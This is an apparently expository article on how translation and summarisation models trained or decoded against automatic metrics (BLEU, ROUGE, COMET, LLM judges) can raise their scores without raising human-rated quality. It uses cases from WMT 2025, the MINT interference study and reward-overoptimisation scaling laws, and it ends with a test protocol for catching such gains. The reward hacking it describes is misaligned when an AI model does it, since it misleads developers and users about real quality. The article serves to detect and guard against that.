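*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports both BLEU scores and human ratings for a neural system built for Google Translate. The researchers trained the model by likelihood and then applied RL, using a sentence-level variant of BLEU as the reward. For English to French, RL raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. Raters scored translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average was 4.46 before RL and 4.44 after it. Human translations averaged 4.82.

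The Google researchers gave three possible reasons: the sample was small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU might be too slight for raters to notice, or BLEU might not match what people value. The second is plausible, since at WMT 2025 human ratings usually confirmed a difference only when it reached about 3 BLEU. The researchers had enough doubt to leave RL out of their later experiments on production data.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) reported a clearer conflict in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained one news summarisation model to maximise likelihood, one by RL with ROUGE-L as the reward, and one on a mixture of the two objectives. People rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

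| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores was by far the hardest to read. Its summaries tended to end in short, broken-off sentences, which can match words in the reference as well as complete sentences can. The model trained on a mixture of likelihood and ROUGE kept about half of the ROUGE-1 gain, and people rated it slightly above the likelihood-trained model. Unlike ROUGE, the likelihood term discouraged fragments that no human summariser would write.

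### Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT 2025

In a much larger test, the organisers of WMT's 2025 translation competition ranked the same systems by metrics and by human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the automatic ranking as an average of five scores. Three came from the learned metrics XCOMET-XL, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi, and two from the language models GPT-4.1 and Command A, which judged the translations with a standard prompt called GEMBA. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had shown that these metrics work, the organisers used a version of chrF alone.

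Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent, ranked first on automatic metrics in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also rated. Its human rankings were more mixed. A range such as 2–4 below means that the human ratings could not reliably separate the system from its neighbours. The ranks include the human reference, but the last column covers only machine systems.

| Translation | Rank by people | Its score out of 100 | Best machine score |
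|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English–Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Czech–German | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| English–Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Tencent trained the model with GRPO, using a reward that included scores from XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA scores from the language model DeepSeek V3. The automatic ranking used a smaller version of XCOMET and the same GEMBA method with different language models. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this overlap may explain the discrepancy, but nobody has published human ratings of the same model trained without those rewards.

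Results from other systems give this explanation some support. In2x, which used MBR decoding, ranked second for English–Japanese on automatic metrics, but human evaluators placed it between 9th and 16th. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which released the automatic results in August, warned that they might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT's results suggest that the warning should also have covered systems *trained* on metrics.

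The Egyptian Arabic result probably has a different cause. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, when the task called for Egyptian Arabic. The four systems with the best automatic ranks all received human scores below 4, while GPT-4.1, with a much worse automatic rank, received 77. Metrics that don't take the target language as an input would probably miss the use of the wrong variety, even in a system that had never trained on those metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT's low human score is therefore weak evidence that it gamed the metrics.

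The human ratings are also noisy. On English–Japanese items that every annotator rated, the correlation between annotators averaged only 0.28, and for English–Chinese it was 0.23. The rank ranges account for some of this noise, but a difference of one or two places means little.

Shy-hunyuan-MT also did well in human evaluation. Among entrants with open weights and fewer than 20 billion parameters, it was the best in ten language pairs. For English–Chinese it scored higher than GPT-4.1 and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3. A translation researcher later re-examined 40 Serbian documents, marking both errors and passages that read unusually naturally. On the combined measure, the top three were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Shy-hunyuan-MT and the human translation. That was one person's judgement, but it suggests that the system was not just a product of gaming and that the metrics exaggerated a real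 strength.

Using a metric doesn't always inflate a system's automatic rank. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter system, used MBR and quality estimation, but for English–Chinese it ranked fourth on automatic metrics and first in human evaluation. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* describes Direct Quality Optimization, a variant of DPO that uses a quality estimation model in place of human preferences. Human evaluation confirmed that the method improved translations, and the improvement extended to languages left out of that stage of training.

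For 2026, WMT dropped the preliminary automatic ranking and planned to have people rate every system except obviously broken ones. However, WMT describes its references as machine translations that were corrected by people, selected and reviewed by software, or both. If a metric helped select a reference, a related metric may overrate outputs that resemble that reference.

The 2026 test of metrics gives another reason for caution about the reward in Shy-hunyuan-MT. According to figures in *Hy-MT3*, XCOMET-XXL had a system-level agreement with human judgments of 0.822, compared with 0.890 for chrF. Entrants' use of XCOMET in training may have contributed to the lower agreement, but the metric may also have been weak on that year's texts.

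### How one metric distorts its relatives

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, study what they call metric interference, where the evaluation metric, or a related one, has already shaped the outputs. They distinguish direct interference, where a metric is used to pick the final output, from indirect interference, where it affects the model's weights through training or the choice of data.

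For direct interference, they had Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, write 20 candidates for each text and used MBR to choose one. These are their English–Chinese results:

| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 44.46 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 40.21 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 39.14 | 38.91 |

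Selecting by COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points. Without interference, a difference that large would mean a more than 90% chance that people judged the higher-scoring system better. CometKiwi and XCOMET scores also rose, although neither metric was used for selection, while BLEU fell by more than 4 points. A developer would therefore have confirmed the gain if they had used XCOMET as an independent check, but rejected it if they had used BLEU.

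Pombal and colleagues compared individual translations to see where the distortion came from. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of the texts. When they kept the small model and added MBR with COMET, the two metrics still moved together for about 63%, but many more translations scored higher on COMET and lower on chrF. Where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Choosing translations with BLEURT also distorted COMET, though less, probably because the two metrics were trained on similar data.

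The fall in BLEU doesn't prove that the translations got worse. In Freitag and colleagues' experiment, MBR with BLEURT lowered BLEU even though professional translators found fewer errors. Learned metrics can overrate a system that uses MBR, but overlap metrics can also underrate it.

Data from WMT 2024 show both biases. A version of Tower-v2 that used MBR with COMET came first in every language pair by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. Pombal and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy, as WMT did, to measure how well each metric compared this system with its competitors. COMET scored 0.828 despite the interference, about the same as XCOMET and MetricX. chrF scored only 0.596. Against just the strongest competitors, chrF scored 0.456, slightly below the score expected from a metric with no information.

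They also propose a correction, called MintAdjust, which estimates what COMET would have been without interference:

1. Collect translations from a system that didn't use COMET.
2. Score them with COMET and several other metrics.
3. Train a statistical model to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
4. Score the suspect system with the other metrics, and use the prediction in place of its COMET score.

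The correction requires no human ratings, but the benefit was small. Over all comparisons, the corrected score's accuracy was 0.8278, against 0.8277 for plain COMET. Against the strongest competitors, accuracy rose from 0.678 to 0.685. One variant, which used only reference-based metrics and trained on many systems, reached 0.866 over all comparisons, but it was the best of 18 on the same test data, so its advantage may shrink on other data. The other metrics are also partly distorted, which limits what any correction based on them can recover.

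Interference was weaker when a metric only selected training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. Choosing the examples by CometKiwi score instead of at random raised the model's own CometKiwi score from 67.8 to 73.0, but it also raised BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2 and improved every other metric. Because all the metrics improved, the gain was probably real. The best filter was still hard to identify, because each of the three metrics they tried as filters gave the highest score to the model trained on its own selection.

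Language models used as judges have the same problem. In another experiment, MBR with the judge Prometheus 2 raised that judge's average rating from 3.54 to 4.06 while lowering both COMET and chrF. *Hy-MT3*, from November 2026, contains a current example. Its main measure, TransRubric, averages scores from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. The report also gives GEMBA scores from GPT-OSS-120B. These are the averages for four leading models, all with reasoning turned on:

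| Model | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.13 | 82.77 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 91.84 | 83.25 |

The two measures rank the models in opposite orders, and the leader on TransRubric, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, is also one of its judges. This is consistent with a judge favouring its own output, but the GEMBA scores are close and there are no human ratings to check the rankings against. With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trailed several rivals on both measures, so any such bias wasn't always strong enough to put it first.

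Tencent's developers wanted an evaluation method that would both guide development and measure progress, so interference is a concern for their results too. Their 30-billion-parameter model gained 11.8 points over its predecessor on TransRubric and 6.7 on GEMBA. The GEMBA gain supports a substantial improvement, but the size is uncertain because the two scales may not be comparable.

### How hard to optimise

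Even a good metric can become misleading if a developer optimises it for too long. At first, the model usually improves in ways that people prefer and that also raise the score. Raising the score further requires rarer outputs, and a growing share of these score highly because of the metric's errors. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries got worse in this way when the KL penalty was too weak.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every point would have cost too much, so they let a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for people. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, optimised language models against those, and tracked both scores. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the change in the stand-in's score:

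$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how quickly the improvement wears off, and each method has its own values. For best-of-*N* selection, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β. The divergence it produces is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values). Quality then peaks at a gain of 1.25, where *d* is 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 candidates, but 16 already produce a gain of 0.99, about four-fifths of the maximum. The score used for selection keeps rising past the peak, so tracking it won't reveal the decline in quality.

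Larger reward models and more comparison data raised the peak. Adding a KL penalty during RL let the smaller reward model's score go higher at a given distance from the starting model, but didn't measurably improve the stand-in's score at that distance. In those experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early, so a developer can't rely on it to make a faulty reward safe. The study's main weakness is that its stand-in for people is a reward model, which is more consistent than people are and may share faults with the smaller models it trained.

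More recent work tries to predict the start of the curve from real human ratings before any optimisation. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, take a set of outputs that several people have rated, score them with the metric, and calculate what would happen to average human quality if high-scoring outputs became more common. For a small divergence,

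$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + B\cdot\mathrm{KL}, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(J,r)}{\sigma_r}$$

where *J* is human quality, *r* is the metric's score and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of that score. This has the same shape as the best-of-*N* formula, with *B* in place of −β. *A* depends on the correlation between the metric and people, and *B* on how good the outputs are at the extremes of the metric's scale.

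Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and human ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then *A* is 7.1, and at a KL divergence of 0.1 the first term gives a predicted gain of 2.2 points. If *B* is −5, the predicted gain falls to 1.7. Another metric with the same correlation could have a different *B* and therefore a different gain, so a metric's average agreement with people isn't enough to judge it as a training target.

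Choi and colleagues tested the method on ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated *A* and *B* from 30% of the outputs and predicted the curve for the rest. Using both gave more accurate predictions than using *A* alone. But they tested only divergences up to 0.1, and even choosing the better of two outputs produces 0.19. In a small DPO experiment, with a reward model in place of people, the actual gain was about half the ideal gain at the same divergence. The method could help a developer reject a poor metric before training, but it can't locate the peak of a long RL run.

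### A test protocol

Telling a real gain from a gamed one takes more than one check, because different checks catch different faults. Checks that need little time or compute can run on every checkpoint, and the human comparison can wait until there is a serious candidate.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| List every metric that shaped the outputs | the headline score, or a close relative, is on the list |
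| Score with unrelated metrics | the training metric rises while the others stay level or fall |
| Measure length and repetition | the gain disappears when the outputs are equally long |
| Measure copying and identify the language | more untranslated text, or the wrong language, script or variety |
| Read the outputs on which metrics disagree most | the same odd phrase or omission keeps appearing |
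| Compare outputs blind with those of the old model | people have no preference, or prefer the old model |
| Follow a stopping rule set in advance | the reward rises while independent measures have levelled off |

The list should cover data filtering, rewards, decoding, checkpoint selection and any automatic selection of references. A larger or smaller version of a listed metric isn't independent, and neither is another judge from the same model family.

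A reasonable set of unrelated metrics for translation is a learned metric that played no part in development, a language model judge from a different developer, and chrF. They are useful together because they have different weaknesses. When Kim and colleagues put references in the wrong language, the learned metrics' rankings of nine systems changed, while chrF's barely did. When the references contained wrong names, chrF was less reliable than the learned metrics. If all three scores rise, the gain is probably real. If only chrF falls, the developer needs human ratings before rejecting the model.

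The developer can quickly compare the new model's output length and repetition with the old model's. A test like Solway's, which cut the SFT model's summaries at the first line break, shows whether the new model has learned anything beyond when to stop. If the new outputs are longer, the developer can compare pairs of similar length or correct for length statistically.

Copying is easy to measure as the share of four-word sequences in the output that also occur in the source. At WMT 2025, Kocmi and colleagues tested whether copying could inflate CometKiwi scores. References scored 0.55 on average and untranslated source text 0.23. A text with its first half copied from the source and its second half taken from the reference scored 0.38, while the second half of the reference alone scored 0.41. Copying the first half therefore lowered the score only slightly more than omitting it, so the scores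 barely distinguish two errors that a reader would want to tell apart.

They also ran a language identification program on every system's outputs and flagged systems that used the wrong language in more than 10% of them. That threshold is a sensible start, but the program often mistook Serbian in Latin script for Croatian. Such programs may also miss differences between varieties, such as Egyptian and Standard Arabic, so a native speaker should read a few dozen outputs.

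The most informative outputs to read are those where the training metric rose sharply and another metric fell. Reading ten or twenty of them can reveal a shared fault that doesn't show in the average score. There are plenty to read, because metrics often disagree. At WMT, for 24% of translated paragraphs, two metrics' rankings of the same translation differed by at least 60% of the length of the system ranking.

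In the blind comparison, raters should see the source and both outputs in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. The inputs should be new and chosen at random, because examples picked for their metric gains would bias the result. If people truly prefer the new model 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons without ties give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the same chance requires about 800. Raters also need to know how to treat faults that affect a whole text. Some of WMT's raters marked every word of a Serbian translation as wrong because it was in the Latin script, and their scores for such texts ranged from 10 to 90.

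The choice of baseline also matters. Comparing an RL model with a briefly trained SFT model can make the reward seem responsible for a gain that longer SFT would also have produced, as the instruction-following results with BLEU showed. The fairest baseline is the best model the developer could have trained with the same data and computation but without using the metric.

A stopping rule might end training after two checkpoints in a row show no improvement on an independent measure, and keep the best earlier checkpoint. Recording each checkpoint's KL divergence from the starting model helps show whether training is still changing the model without further gain. Because the checkpoint is chosen for its high score on the independent measure, that score will be slightly too high, so the final comparison needs new inputs and, if possible, raters who have seen none of the earlier outputs.
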